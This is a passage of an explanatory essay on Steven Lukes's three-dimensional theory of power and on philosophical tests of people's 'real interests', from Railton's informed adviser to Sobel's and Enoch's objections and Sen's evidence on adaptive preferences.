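"Nature" also has two meanings here. It can refer to what all human beings need to flourish, for which Lukes turns to the list of basic capabilities drawn up by Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. It can also refer to a particular person's identity. Lukes cites a story by the Indian writer Rabindranath Tagore in which the narrator has known herself for fifteen years only as the second daughter-in-law of her husband's family, until she stands alone by the sea and realises that she is also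 someone else.

People can dominate others by refusing to recognise their identity, but Lukes thinks they can also do so by imposing too much recognition. A gay man may regard his sexuality as private, for example, but activists may press him to declare it and show solidarity. Even if they are campaigning for his rights, they may make him less free to live as he sees fit.

Lukes acknowledges that some of these interpretations are incompatible. A nun's identity may require obedience to her superior, while a list of what humans need to flourish may include control over one's own life. Spinoza's phrase therefore helps researchers think of questions but gives no single test for answering them.

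*What's Wrong with Domination?*, an article on the second edition, criticises Lukes for concentrating on being dominated and not defining dominance or the relationship between the two sides. It links these omissions to the difficulty of distinguishing domination from social control in general. That distinction is hard to draw, because a teacher who makes a bored child learn fractions is also impeding the child from living as its judgment dictates. The article proposes replacing the single concept with several, for different modes of domination that have different moral implications.

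### Three senses of "interests"

Domination also has to work against people's interests, and Lukes now distinguished three meanings of that word. Interests may be *preferences*, whether people reveal them in votes and purchases or hold them as unheard grievances.

*Welfare interests* are the things people generally need to live satisfactorily by their own standards, such as health, food, shelter, personal security and an unpolluted environment. People have an interest in these things whether or not they want them. Lukes says conditions that damage your health are against your interests "even if you actively seek to promote them".

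*Well-being interests* concern what a worthwhile life consists of, as well as the means to it. They include a person's long-term goals and their preferences about their own preferences, such as a gambler's wish that he did not want to gamble. People can knowingly act against these interests, as the gambler does when he goes back to the casino.

In the Gary case, Lukes had to ask in 1974 what a resident who does not mind the smoke would choose if he were free of US Steel's power. By 2005 he could say directly that clean air is in the resident's welfare interests, because smoke damages his lungs whatever he thinks of it. The new account avoids an uncertain prediction, but it also removes the resident's right to decide what is in his interests, which had been Lukes's safeguard against tyrants.

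### The believer who refuses treatment

These kinds of interests can conflict, and Lukes gives an example from Clarissa Hayward. Some fundamentalist Christians refuse medical treatment that would save their lives because they believe it violates God's will and would damn them eternally. A believer has a welfare interest in the treatment. But she prefers to refuse it, and refusing also serves her well-being interest as she understands it, since obedience to God is the purpose of her life. Lukes asks which of these is her "real" interest.

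Spinoza's phrase does not settle the question. The treatment serves her nature if that means the nature of a living creature that needs to stay alive, but violates it if that means her identity as a believer. Her judgment is equally hard to assess. If God does damn people for accepting treatment, her reasoning is excellent, because a few more years of life are worth little compared with eternity.

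Someone could say that her church has misled her, but that would require evidence about the church as well as about medicine, including whether she had heard other Christians defend the treatment and whether her family would shun her for accepting it. If she had heard such a defense and her family would not shun her, a doctor could still think she was making a terrible mistake, but he would have little reason to call her dominated.

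### Real interests for a purpose

Lukes answers that none of a person's interests is the real one in every context. As he had told Benton, which interest counts as real depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, so he does not expect identifying it to resolve moral conflicts.

Judgments about people's real interests can depend heavily on the researcher's framework. The political scientist Adam Przeworski asked why workers consent to capitalism, and took their real interests to be material. He argued that they consent because they can improve their living standards within the system, and that they will stop if their share falls too low. On this account, a steelworker who accepts the smoke along with a good wage is acting in his real interests. A researcher who takes real interests to be basic capabilities would consider the damage to his health and might conclude the opposite.

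Both researchers could be right, because the job may be the best one available to the steelworker and still be bad for him. But they disagree about whether he complies against his real interests. Lukes says that each must justify the framework, but it is not obvious how explanatory success could do this. An interest that a man does not recognise cannot be his reason for acting. Identifying it mainly shows that his behaviour is puzzling and needs explaining. Przeworski finds nothing puzzling about a worker who accepts good wages, so his theory and a theory of capabilities partly explain different things.

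The doctor treating the Christian has to decide whether to respect her refusal, rather than explain her behaviour. He needs a moral reason for his decision, such as her right to control what happens to her body, and choosing an explanatory framework will not give him one.

### The power to mislead

Lukes also revised the meaning of false consciousness. He thought the term had unwelcome historical associations, but that we could remove them by using it to mean "the power to mislead" and dropping the suggestion that the critic has access to truths nobody else can reach. He counts censorship, disinformation, treating adults as children, and encouraging faulty reasoning as forms of this power. He also includes *naturalization*, which means making something people could change look like a fact of nature.

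The advantage of this version is that we can often check whether someone has misled people. If a company tells a town that its smoke is harmless, a doctor can show that the statement is false without claiming to know the townspeople's interests better than they do. They already want to be healthy, and the company has misinformed them about how to stay healthy.

This is harder to apply to values, since medical evidence cannot refute the belief that a good wife obeys. But such beliefs often rest on factual claims. Many Victorians thought that wives should obey because women were naturally submissive, and Mill replied that what people called the nature of women was "an eminently artificial thing". If he was right, a wife who valued obedience because she thought women were naturally submissive had a false belief that she could correct. A wife who valued it because she thought God had commanded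 it would not have been mistaken in the same way.

Przeworski doubted that falsehood could explain mass consent, because he thought delusions could not last on a mass scale. Lukes answers by citing the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who observed that fooling people briefly can be enough, because the effects may be impossible to undo. For example, a government that lies to win support for a war may have already fought it by the time the public learns the truth.

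Misleading people counts as domination only if it works against their interests. Friends who lie to a woman about their Saturday plans so that they can give her a surprise party mislead her for her benefit. Leiter argues that the falsity of ideological beliefs, in Marx's sense, lies in their being against the interests of the people who accept them. Lukes similarly says that the third dimension of power works against people's interests *by* misleading them. His new version of false consciousness therefore still needs an account of interests, although the interest at stake can often be one that the victims recognise.

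Lukes defended the idea again in a later essay, "In Defense of 'False Consciousness'". The legal theorist Bernard Harcourt replied in *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault, to the Present* (2011), objecting that Lukes treated false consciousness as incompatible with "truth regimes", Foucault's term for the arrangements by which a society decides what counts as true. Harcourt sees important resemblances between the two ideas. A critic can use both, by showing that a company's claim about smoke is false and then asking why the town trusted the company's scientists more than its own doctors.

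### How far Lukes retreated

In 1974 Lukes offered one definition of power and one test of real interests, which was B's choice under relative autonomy. By 2005 he had given up much of this, and recognised several kinds of interests with no general rule for ranking them. He still insisted on the right to judge people's interests from outside, and did so more openly than before, since he now described the third dimension of power as working against interests that an observer imputes to people who do not recognise them.

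Lukes's new definition of domination also seems to require that people have a real interest in their own autonomy. He had considered in 1974 whether they have such an interest, and had worried that recognizing one would turn nearly all influence into power. Suppose a slave has a kind master who lets him do as he likes and keeps him fed, sheltered and healthy. The slave's preferences and welfare interests are both satisfied. If domination has to work against people's interests, the master dominates the slave only if living by his own judgment is itself one of the slave's interests.

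Lukes can accept this more easily than he could have in 1974. He no longer thinks all power over people is domination, so he can say that the conductor has power over the violinist without implying that the conductor violates her autonomy. But he still has to say when a restriction makes someone less free to live by their own judgment, and the seat-belt law shows he was not sure.

The purpose-relative account of real interests is too weak to condemn domination by itself. A landlord could answer any criticism by choosing a framework in which deference serves his tenants' interests, and Lukes could reply only that the framework explains less or lacks justification. Lukes can say more by drawing on his account of domination, in which people have welfare interests regardless of what they want, and being less free is bad for them. He would have to defend these as moral claims. In 2005, then, Lukes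 seems to have weakened his claim about what makes interests "real" while strengthening his account of what is wrong with domination, although he left much of the argument for that account to others.

### Replies from Morriss and Haugaard

The philosopher Peter Morriss had long argued that power is an ability, so he welcomed Lukes's admission that the old concept was flawed. But Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argues that the admission undermines the position Lukes still wants to defend. He thinks Lukes can rescue that position by realising that he is not using a concept of power at all.

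This seems a fair description of the 1974 definition, and Lukes more or less agreed when he said that it had really defined how people secure compliance to domination. It also weakens the old comparison with Dahl. If Dahl was studying who can get others to do things, and Lukes was studying how the powerful get people to accept what harms them, they were studying different subjects, and Lukes had not shown that his view was better than Dahl's. His question about consent is still just as important.

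Mark Haugaard thinks that even the revised account still relies too much on the idea that power is bad. In *The four dimensions of power* (2020), he compares power to electricity, which can light a room or execute a prisoner. He argues that domination usually depends on giving people something they want. An exploited worker may put up with an employer because the job provides a wage and membership of a group. A theorist who looks only for harm would miss much of the reason the worker stays.

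Haugaard also rejects the search for the best general definition, and compares concepts to tools. British sailors once called the left side of a ship "larboard", which was hard to tell from "starboard" when someone shouted it in a gale. In the nineteenth century the Admiralty replaced it with "port", which worked better but was no truer a name for the left side of a ship.

Lukes's purpose-relative account of real interests has much in common with this. But everybody on a ship wants to avoid the rocks, whereas landlords and tenants may want a theory of interests for quite different purposes. Haugaard addresses this problem by describing how power works before evaluating it, so that readers can accept his description even if they reject his moral conclusions. This is good practice, although Lukes would doubt that anyone can describe domination without making a moral judgement.

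In *Reflections on phronetic social science*, Clegg, Flyvbjerg and Haugaard discuss what might replace the concept of false consciousness. Haugaard says that the term gave social scientists an unacceptable privilege, and that Lukes later acknowledged this. That overstates the concession, because Lukes criticised Marxists who had been dogmatic about other people's interests but defended taking a view from outside. Haugaard prefers to speak of consciousness raising. He thinks that people know a great deal about their society without putting it into words, and that a critic can help them to say it and then question it, but only if the critic's description seems true to them.

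This gives people a veto over what critics say about them, much as Lukes's 1974 test did. But a conspiracy theory can also ring true, so critics still need evidence. Haugaard makes this point himself with a story about Bent Flyvbjerg, who had studied planning in the Danish city of Aalborg. During a radio debate, a city alderman waved a sheet of statistics and said Flyvbjerg's numbers were wrong. Flyvbjerg sent him the raw data and asked him to identify the errors. Three weeks later the alderman returned the data with a note saying his staff had found none.

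### The third edition and the preface of 2025

The 2021 edition of *Power* added two chapters. One, "Domination and Consent", connects Lukes's work with *neo-republicanism*, a theory of freedom developed by philosophers such as Philip Pettit. Neo-republicans hold that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary or uncontrolled will, even if that person never interferes with them. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, Lukes quotes the view that anyone who has a master is dominated, whether the master is "good, bad or indifferent". On this view, the slave of a kind master is dominated even if the slave is no worse off in any other way.

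Lukes does not accept the whole theory. Pettit holds that a bank does not dominate a customer when it refuses a loan by ordinary banking standards, because it has no particular wish about how the customer should act. Lukes thinks this puts too much weight on what the powerful intend and too little on whose interests are at stake. A bank that routinely refuses loans to a whole neighbourhood can do great harm even if none of its staff have thought about the residents.

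The other new chapter, "Exploring the Third Dimension", discusses cases such as a polluted shantytown in Argentina, which the sociologist Javier Auyero and his co-author Débora Swistun described in *Flammable*. Lukes takes the idea of "toxic uncertainty" from their book. The residents lived beside a petrochemical plant and heard conflicting things about what it was doing to them. A visit to the doctor might have changed the contented resident's mind in Gary, but people in the shantytown had trouble finding anyone whose answer they could trust, which made it harder for them to identify the harm and act together. Power can evidently mislead people by making the truth too difficult for them to work out, even when it doesn't give them a false belief.

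In a reply to Dowding published around the same time, Lukes argued that when people seem to accept domination willingly, the likely reason is power rather than the good luck of those who benefit. He added that power can be hidden even from people who study it. That may be true, but it makes his claim about likelihood harder to support, because researchers cannot count the hidden cases.

Lukes wrote a preface in 2025 for a new edition, which Bloomsbury published in March 2026. In it he explains how the dimensions of power can work together. Censorship may first make people afraid to say certain things, then lead them to censor themselves, and eventually to believe what they have been repeating.

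Most of the new political material concerns Donald Trump's second term as US president. Lukes argues that Trump's power over his voters is partly third-dimensional. They appear to support him willingly, but they are largely unaware of or indifferent to how he secures this support, which works against many of their interests, such as social security and public health.

On Lukes's own 2005 account, this shows at most that their votes conflict with some of their welfare interests. A voter may knowingly support a policy that will cost her money because she cares more about immigration or abortion. A richer voter on the other side may likewise choose a candidate who will raise her taxes, and we don't need a theory of domination to explain either choice.

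Lukes has a better case where Trump's supporters rely on false statements. He traces these to the exaggerated claim about the size of the crowd at Trump's first inauguration, which photographs could refute. But he also says that such rhetoric works more by evoking sentiments than by giving people information to believe. If so, some people who repeat such claims may be showing which side they are on, as Havel's greengrocer did with the sign in his window, and those who never believed the claims have not been misled by them.

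## Real interests as what a better-informed person would choose

A voter who believes a false claim about a candidate might well vote for someone else if she learned the truth. Several theorists build on this idea, arguing that a person's real interests depend on an *idealised preference*, which is what the person would want with better information, reasoning or freedom. As in Lukes's 1974 test, people remain the judges of their own interests, but from a better position.

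Anyone who proposes such a standard has to answer Benton's question of why one set of conditions should count for more than another.

### Trying both policies

By William Connolly's test, which Lukes quoted, one policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person would choose its results after experiencing the results of both. The resident of Gary who doesn't mind the smoke, for example, would live for some years with smoke controls and some years without them, and then say which he preferred.

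Connolly thought that no choice of conditions could be neutral. He observed in *On 'Interests' in Politics* (1972) that every serious definition of interests refers somewhere to what people want, but that each gives special weight to wants formed in certain circumstances and draws attention away from others.

The case for relying on experience is that people often settle such questions this way. Someone who has always breathed smoky air can only guess how it compares with clean air. Some people also meet Connolly's conditions in real life, for example by moving to another town and later moving back, so a researcher can sometimes ask them which they prefer.

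But experience is a poor guide to harm that develops slowly. Lung disease can take decades to appear, and a man who spent five years in each kind of town might notice only that wages were higher in the smoky one. If a policy is fatal, those it kills cannot go on to compare it with the alternative. Experience can also change the person choosing. Someone who has tried both heroin and abstinence may choose heroin because he is now addicted.

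### Knowledge and freedom

Gilabert sets out two tests of real interests that the philosopher Raymond Geuss described in 1981. On the *perfect knowledge* test, your real interests are those you would form if you knew all the facts about your situation and knew what would satisfy you. On the *optimal conditions* test, they are those you would form in conditions of freedom, which Geuss takes to mean that you are not deprived or coerced and have correct information.

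With perfect knowledge, a steelworker in Gary would know what the smoke was doing to his lungs, but he might still be too poor to risk his job. Optimal conditions would remove the poverty as well. Gilabert notes that the two tests could give the same results, since people may need to be free to gain perfect knowledge, and full freedom may include having it.

The reasons for these conditions are fairly clear. Satisfying a want that depends on a mistake tends to disappoint, and a choice made in poverty or under threat mainly shows what someone will put up with. Both conditions have problems, though. Some people might know everything and still form monstrous interests. Geuss thinks this objection is too moralistic, and he seems to be right, because a cruel man's interests can conflict with what he ought to do.

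The optimal conditions test may also be too utopian to tell us much about people in their current circumstances. Gilabert answers that most people are not too deprived or ignorant to glimpse something better, and that a critic can use the test to recommend moving towards it. This use of the test is reasonable, but it only lets the critic say that the people of Gary should have more information and less to fear, not what they would choose if they did.

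### What people would agree on together

Connolly and Geuss each start with the choices of one person, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas starts with a discussion about a rule. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1976), he requires that everyone affected by the rule have the chance to take part, that "no force except that of the better argument is exercised", and that the participants have no motive except a shared search for the truth. If they agree on the rule under these conditions, they have found a *generalisable interest*, a need that all of them can share.

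Habermas uses this imaginary discussion to examine existing societies. He asks how a society's members would have interpreted their needs, and which rules they would have accepted, if they had decided through such a discussion and had known enough about the limits their society had to work within. If the existing rules ignore a need that they would have recognised, the society is suppressing a generalisable interest.

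Habermas expects people to compromise when their interests cannot be shared. A company's workers and shareholders, for example, may have to compromise over how to divide its revenue. He regards a compromise as justified only if the interests cannot be shared and the parties have roughly equal power. Otherwise he calls it a "pseudo-compromise". Gary's smoke ordinance of 1962 would probably fail both conditions, because everybody has an interest in breathing clean air and because US Steel was powerful enough to influence the ordinance without having to do anything.

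Habermas gives a more ambitious reason than the others for privileging his conditions. He claims that anyone who starts to argue about a rule already assumes that the better argument should win. If so, the conditions would not be Habermas's personal choice, since Benton also accepts them as soon as he asks for a reason.

This argument is clever, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to. A man who argues with his neighbours about smoke may commit himself to hearing their reasons about the rules they all live under, but that does not mean the discussion could settle whether he would be happier in the mill or on a farm. The argument also does not apply to a villager who prefers to ask an elder, because that villager has not started to argue.

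Habermas largely agrees with Benton on who can confirm a claim about interests. A social scientist can ascribe interests to a group only as a hypothesis, and only a real discussion among the people concerned would confirm it directly. The scientist can get indirect evidence by correctly predicting what people will fight over when a conflict breaks out. To count this as evidence, Habermas has to assume that the interests people fight for are close enough to the ones they would defend in an honest argument.

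He also considers other kinds of indirect evidence, drawing on a survey by the sociologist Claus Offe. One kind comes from comparing political systems to see which demands each excludes, as Crenson did on a small scale with Gary and East Chicago. Offe pointed out that the systems usually differ in other ways too, and that the comparison cannot reveal a demand that both exclude. Crenson could find that Gary had kept smoke off the agenda for longer than East Chicago, but not which issues both cities had kept off it.

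### Railton's informed adviser

The most precise of these standards comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, in his 1986 article "Moral Realism". Railton starts with an actual person, A. He then imagines giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with all the facts and scientific laws that bear on A's body, mind, circumstances and history. He calls the resulting person A+. Roughly:

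*X is in A's interest if A+ would want A to want X, supposing that A+ were about to be in A's position.*

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much they would help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, which would even ease Lonnie's homesickness.

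The account relies on what A+ would advise A to do, rather than what A+ would want for himself, because the two need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he needs no more, but he may well want A to get some. Benton's worry about personal identity is also less pressing on this account, because A+ keeps A's upbringing and gains only knowledge and better reasoning.

Railton answers the demand for a reason by appealing to hindsight. People often find that they wanted something out of ignorance or confusion, and wish they had never pursued it. If Lonnie learned that he would feel this way about the milk, his current craving would hardly seem to him a good reason to drink it.

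A+ can also rank a person's interests, such as a steelworker's wage and his health. Railton distinguishes what is *a* good for someone from what is *the* good for them on balance.

In practice, informing someone can change the wants we are trying to discover. A doctor who shows the contented resident photographs of diseased lungs gives him facts but also frightens him. Railton notes that even asking people about their preferences can change the preferences they express, and he recommends caution about any claim that overlooks such effects.

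A more serious limitation for a radical theory of power is that Railton's standard corrects only for ignorance and poor reasoning. A Victorian wife may value obedience for its own sake because of how her parents raised her. Her informed self has had the same upbringing, and may still value obedience despite knowing everything about the law, her husband and the alternatives. The standard therefore detects power that works by misleading people much more easily than power that works by forming their values.

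### When the order of experience changes the verdict

Other philosophers doubt that anyone could occupy A+'s position. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that identifying a person's well-being with what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable.

Suppose Ruth could live on a small island or in a large city. She would give either life 5 points on its own merits. But she would come to miss company on the island and quiet in the city, so she would give 2 extra points to whichever life she tried second.

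| Order in which Ruth tries the two lives | Island | City | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island, then city | 5 | 7 | City |
| City, then island | 7 | 5 | Island |

Ruth has experienced both lives in each case, so Connolly's test implies both that the city is more in her interest and that the island is. Averaging the scores gives a tie at 6 points each, but Ruth has a clear preference by the end of each case, so the tie doesn't represent her opinion in either.

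We might try to keep the first life from affecting her judgment of the second. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online outline of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways in which an informed self could live through the options. A "serial" self lives them one after another and remembers them all. But Ruth's island life might be that of someone who has never seen a city, and a self who remembers a city cannot find out what that is like. Sobel's own example is a first kiss, which someone who has already kissed many people cannot experience as a first.

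An "amnesia" self forgets each life before starting the next, so that she experiences each as it would really be. But someone must eventually compare the lives. If Ruth gets all her memories back, she may remember being certain on the island that she had the best possible life, and being equally certain in the city. She then has two sincere judgments and no obvious way to choose between them.

*Against utilitarianism* is an outline that responds to a question about whether Sobel's argument also threatens coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for basing an AI system's goals on idealised preferences. It identifies the weak point in Sobel's argument as the demand that the informed self never make a mistake. Every moral theory will face some cases that nobody can work out, so a demand for perfection would rule out every theory. The outline also reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that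 the informed self could compare lives in pairs, since a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa doubts that the informed self needs to see a life from the inside to judge it.

One reader who commented on the outline proposed that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, we should treat the lives as incomparable. Another pointed out that many comparisons are easy. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up, we know that Alice had the better day. A defender of Sobel can answer that easy cases do not show that every pair of lives can be ranked.

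That is true, but a theory of power doesn't need to rank every pair. If Ruth's two lives are incomparable, a critic has no grounds for telling her she chose the wrong one. Clean air is more like the case of the baboons, because people who move from smoke to clean air will probably agree with people who move the other way.

The order of experience is a bigger problem in cases such as the women's groups of Andhra Pradesh. Their members had lived with traditions of deference before they experienced more independence, and might have welcomed the change partly as a relief. A researcher would also want to hear from women who grew up with more independence and then married into families that expected deference. If both groups preferred independence, the order of experience could not explain their preference.

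### An adviser who is too different

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One, which resembles Sobel's, is that an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that no settled personality remained to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

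Her other objection is that even if the adviser could exist, a person may have no reason to follow its advice. For example, a man who lacks empathy freely tells his friends about their faults. His informed self would need empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and may then want him to be gentler. But the man doesn't care about the things that motivate his informed self. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

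This matters because these tests are attractive mainly because they judge people by their own standards. If A+ has become a stranger to A, his advice is only another outsider's opinion. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle also requires that the ends by which we judge someone's life not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

Railton has a partial answer, because A+ is choosing on A's behalf. An adviser who loves chocolate can recommend apple pie to someone who hates chocolate. But A+ still has to weigh the friends' discomfort against the pleasure of speaking freely, and his feelings will shape that judgment in ways the blunt man's would not.

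Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends informed preferences against the charge that they are alien to the person. If I would like butter pecan ice cream once I tried it, then it suits me even if I don't want it now. Visitors to a town ask local people about restaurants, and few would refuse to ask because learning more might give them strange new desires. The argument is convincing for ice cream, because tasting it barely changes a person's character. It is less convincing for the blunt man, who would have to become a different sort of person to understand what he was missing.

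Beaulieu (1997) suggests treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the blunt man has sometimes wished he were kinder, his empathetic adviser appeals to a motive he already has. Rosati's objection seems to stand if he has no such wish.

Norlin's simpler repair is to give the adviser only what the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such limited knowledge would suit political disputes much better than omniscience. The adviser to the contented resident of Gary could be the resident himself, a week after a long talk with a doctor, and he could tell us what he thought. But the test would miss harms that nobody yet knows about, as it would have missed the harm of smoking to early smokers.

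Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how anyone could tell what an informed self would want. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If we say the festival would be good for him because he already loves music, his interests depend on his present wants. If we say he would come to love music if fully informed, it is unclear why this should matter to him now. And if we cannot say what informed David would want, the theory seems to imply only that David's good is whatever he would think it is.

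This is a problem for Railton, who wanted facts about people's good to be independent of what they think. It is less of a problem for a theory of power, which requires only that people can be wrong about what would satisfy them. David can be wrong about that even if his interests depend on his tastes. Even if he isn't a music lover yet, he has as good a reason to go to the festival as Sobel has to try butter pecan, as long as he would enjoy it once he got there.

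### Why correct a wish at all?

The philosopher David Enoch questioned the whole strategy in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?". His targets included *subjectivists*, who hold that things are good for people because people want them. Many subjectivists count only informed wants, and Enoch asked what justified this restriction.

He compared this with checking the time. You have a reason to put a fresh battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be right. But if the position of the hands *made* it three o'clock, a watch could never be wrong and you would have no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for you, it is hard to see what is wrong with an uninformed want. And if informed wants are better because they are more likely to be for things that are good, then something other than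 wanting must make those things good.

According to Enoch, subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. They can easily explain why actual wants should count, but counting them means saying that milk is good for Lonnie. Appealing to informed wants gives more believable answers, but the obvious reason for doing so contradicts subjectivism.

Sobel replies that the informed self needs to be accurate about the *options*. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream people like best, where tasters clean their palates between flavours and try them in varying orders. The testers don't have to know the right answer in advance. They only want each taster to respond to what the ice cream is really like. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she has falsely imagined rather than the one she would get. A subjectivist can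 therefore discount her wish without assuming that anything is good independently of what people want.

This is a good reply, but it leaves Sobel open to his own earlier objection. He accepts that the case for informed preferences depends on a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like, and weakens if nobody could have one. Ruth cannot rid herself of the island's influence the way ice cream tasters clean their palates. Even so, in 2009 Sobel still thought that informed desires offered the most plausible account of well-being. Enoch was not satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had, however, conceded in 2005 that subjectivists are in a better position if they propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value rather than describe them.

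Sobel's reply also answers part of Benton's demand. It gives a reason to privilege knowledge of the options, because a want based on false beliefs is in a sense a want for something else, but it gives no reason to privilege freedom from A's power. The steelworker who stays quiet about smoke for fear of losing his job may have an accurate idea of clean air, and the wife whose parents taught her to value obedience may have an accurate idea of independence. The steelworker's fear affects what he does about his want, so he needs safety to express it. It is much harder to find a reason of this kind for discounting the wife's want.

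### Evidence of an interest

Gilabert makes a related point about Geuss's two tests. If people would form an interest under favourable conditions, that may be good evidence that they really have it, but it doesn't explain what makes the interest real. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 40 degrees is evidence that a child has a fever but doesn't cause the fever. He acknowledges that Geuss's tests could instead be a form of subjectivism, in which the informed choice does make the interest real.

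The two readings can be hard to tell apart because they may agree about every case. *On the limits of idealized values* locates the difference in the words "and because". A subjectivist of this kind holds that something is valuable to a person if, and because, their idealised self would value it. Someone who leaves out "because" could believe that well-informed people notice what was already valuable.

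Railton's view is closer to the evidential reading than his talk of an adviser suggests. In his account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of different drinks. Lonnie-Plus's wish results from those facts. Railton can therefore answer Enoch that we inform the adviser for the same reason that we change a watch battery. But he picks out the relevant facts as those Lonnie-Plus would take into account in deciding what to want, so his explanation of why these facts and not others make up Lonnie's good still depends on the adviser.

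The readings differ in how much authority they give people over their own interests. Suppose the contented resident of Gary talks to several doctors, spends five years in a clean town, fears nobody and still prefers the smoke. If his informed choice determines his interests, he cannot be mistaken about them, and his critics have to concede. If the choice is only evidence of his interests, his critics can accept it as strong evidence and still weigh it against the state of his lungs.

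Imperfect conditions are less of a problem for the evidential reading. Nobody has to become omniscient, because even an hour with a doctor can provide some evidence. Ruth's two verdicts are also less troubling, since evidence often conflicts. But on this reading the resident no longer has the final say, and critics need another account of what makes things good for him, since they can no longer say his choice does.

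## Standards based on basic goods or on how wants are formed

Even if the contented resident's choice does not make the smoke good for him, critics still need a reason to call the smoke bad. They can appeal to things that are good for people whatever they want, such as healthy lungs. Or they can ask how he came to want this, and give his wish less weight if someone who gains from it instilled it. Both approaches address the problem that people who have little often come to want less.

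### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book on this problem, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An *adaptive preference*, in Elster's sense, is a want that a person adjusts, without deliberate choice, to fit what seems attainable. As Lukes explains, Elster thought this happens without our noticing. He distinguished it from learning by experience and from the deliberate self-training that Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend, in which people control how their wants change.

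Adapting is often sensible. A man who can no longer walk may gradually lose interest in playing football and grow fond of chess. He never planned this, so his new tastes are adaptive, but it would be insulting to tell him that he does not really like chess. We therefore can't conclude that a want is against someone's interests just because it is adaptive. We also need to know what the person has lost, and whether somebody took it away.

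Elster doubted that rulers produce such wants. In 1974 Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power might be to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster replied that subjects' resignation may benefit their rulers, but that this doesn't explain the resignation unless someone can show how the benefit helps to cause it. He also found it implausible that rulers cause resignation on purpose, because he thought it was one of the states that are "essentially by-products", which people cannot produce by trying, much as someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake.

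Lukes replied that he saw no reason to think resignation is a state of this kind, though he agreed that anyone who alleges manipulation needs evidence for it. He repeated that power need not be deliberate, and added that there may be feedback of the sort Elster asked for. For example, if a landlord gives the best plots to deferential tenants, their neighbours may learn to defer without the landlord planning it.

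Lukes seems to be right that people can deliberately shape what others want. An anaesthetist can easily put to sleep someone who can't fall asleep by trying. In the same way, a priest or a schoolteacher may be able to make people resigned to poverty, even if nobody can resign themselves to it by an effort of will. Advertisers change people's wants for a living, and AI chatbots can now be used to shift political opinions. But Elster's demand for a mechanism is fair, and a critic has to identify one in each case.

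### The widows of Singur

The best-known evidence for adaptive preferences comes from Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people about their health. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, identify the place as the village of Singur. Lukes reports that 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, although women were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it, so measuring their welfare by their complaints underestimates how badly off they are. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that economists and philosophers often give this as a reason not to equate well-being with happiness.

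Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as indifferent, and none of the widows did. That leaves 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows who said that they were ill, so almost the whole gap comes from answers of "indifferent". This fits Sen's interpretation, because a woman can tell that she has a fever, but she needs some idea of how well she ought to feel before she can call her health indifferent. It also fits an alternative that Lukes mentions in a note, which is that the widows may have known how they felt but kept quiet because women were not supposed to complain.

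Later researchers have tested Sen's more general claim that disadvantaged people fail to notice or report illness, with mixed results. Sen supported it in 2002 by comparing Indian states. People in Kerala live longest and are the most likely to read, but they report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where schools and hospitals are poor, report the least. Comparisons between individuals point the other way. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, used national surveys from 1995 to 2004 and found that the odds of reporting a sickness in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for people who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a survey from 2014.

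Other work supports Sen. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) warn in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India* that self-reports of these diseases are biased because some groups have better access to health care than others. Someone who has never seen a doctor can't report a diagnosis. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* notes that in some poor countries the rich report worse health than the poor, which is hard to believe when the children of the poor are more likely to die.

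These findings may be compatible. The poor may be so much sicker than the rich that they report more illness even while overlooking some of it. The individual comparisons suggest that hardship rarely suppresses reports of illness as completely as it seems to have done among the widows, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. They also group people by education and wealth, whereas Sen compared women with men.

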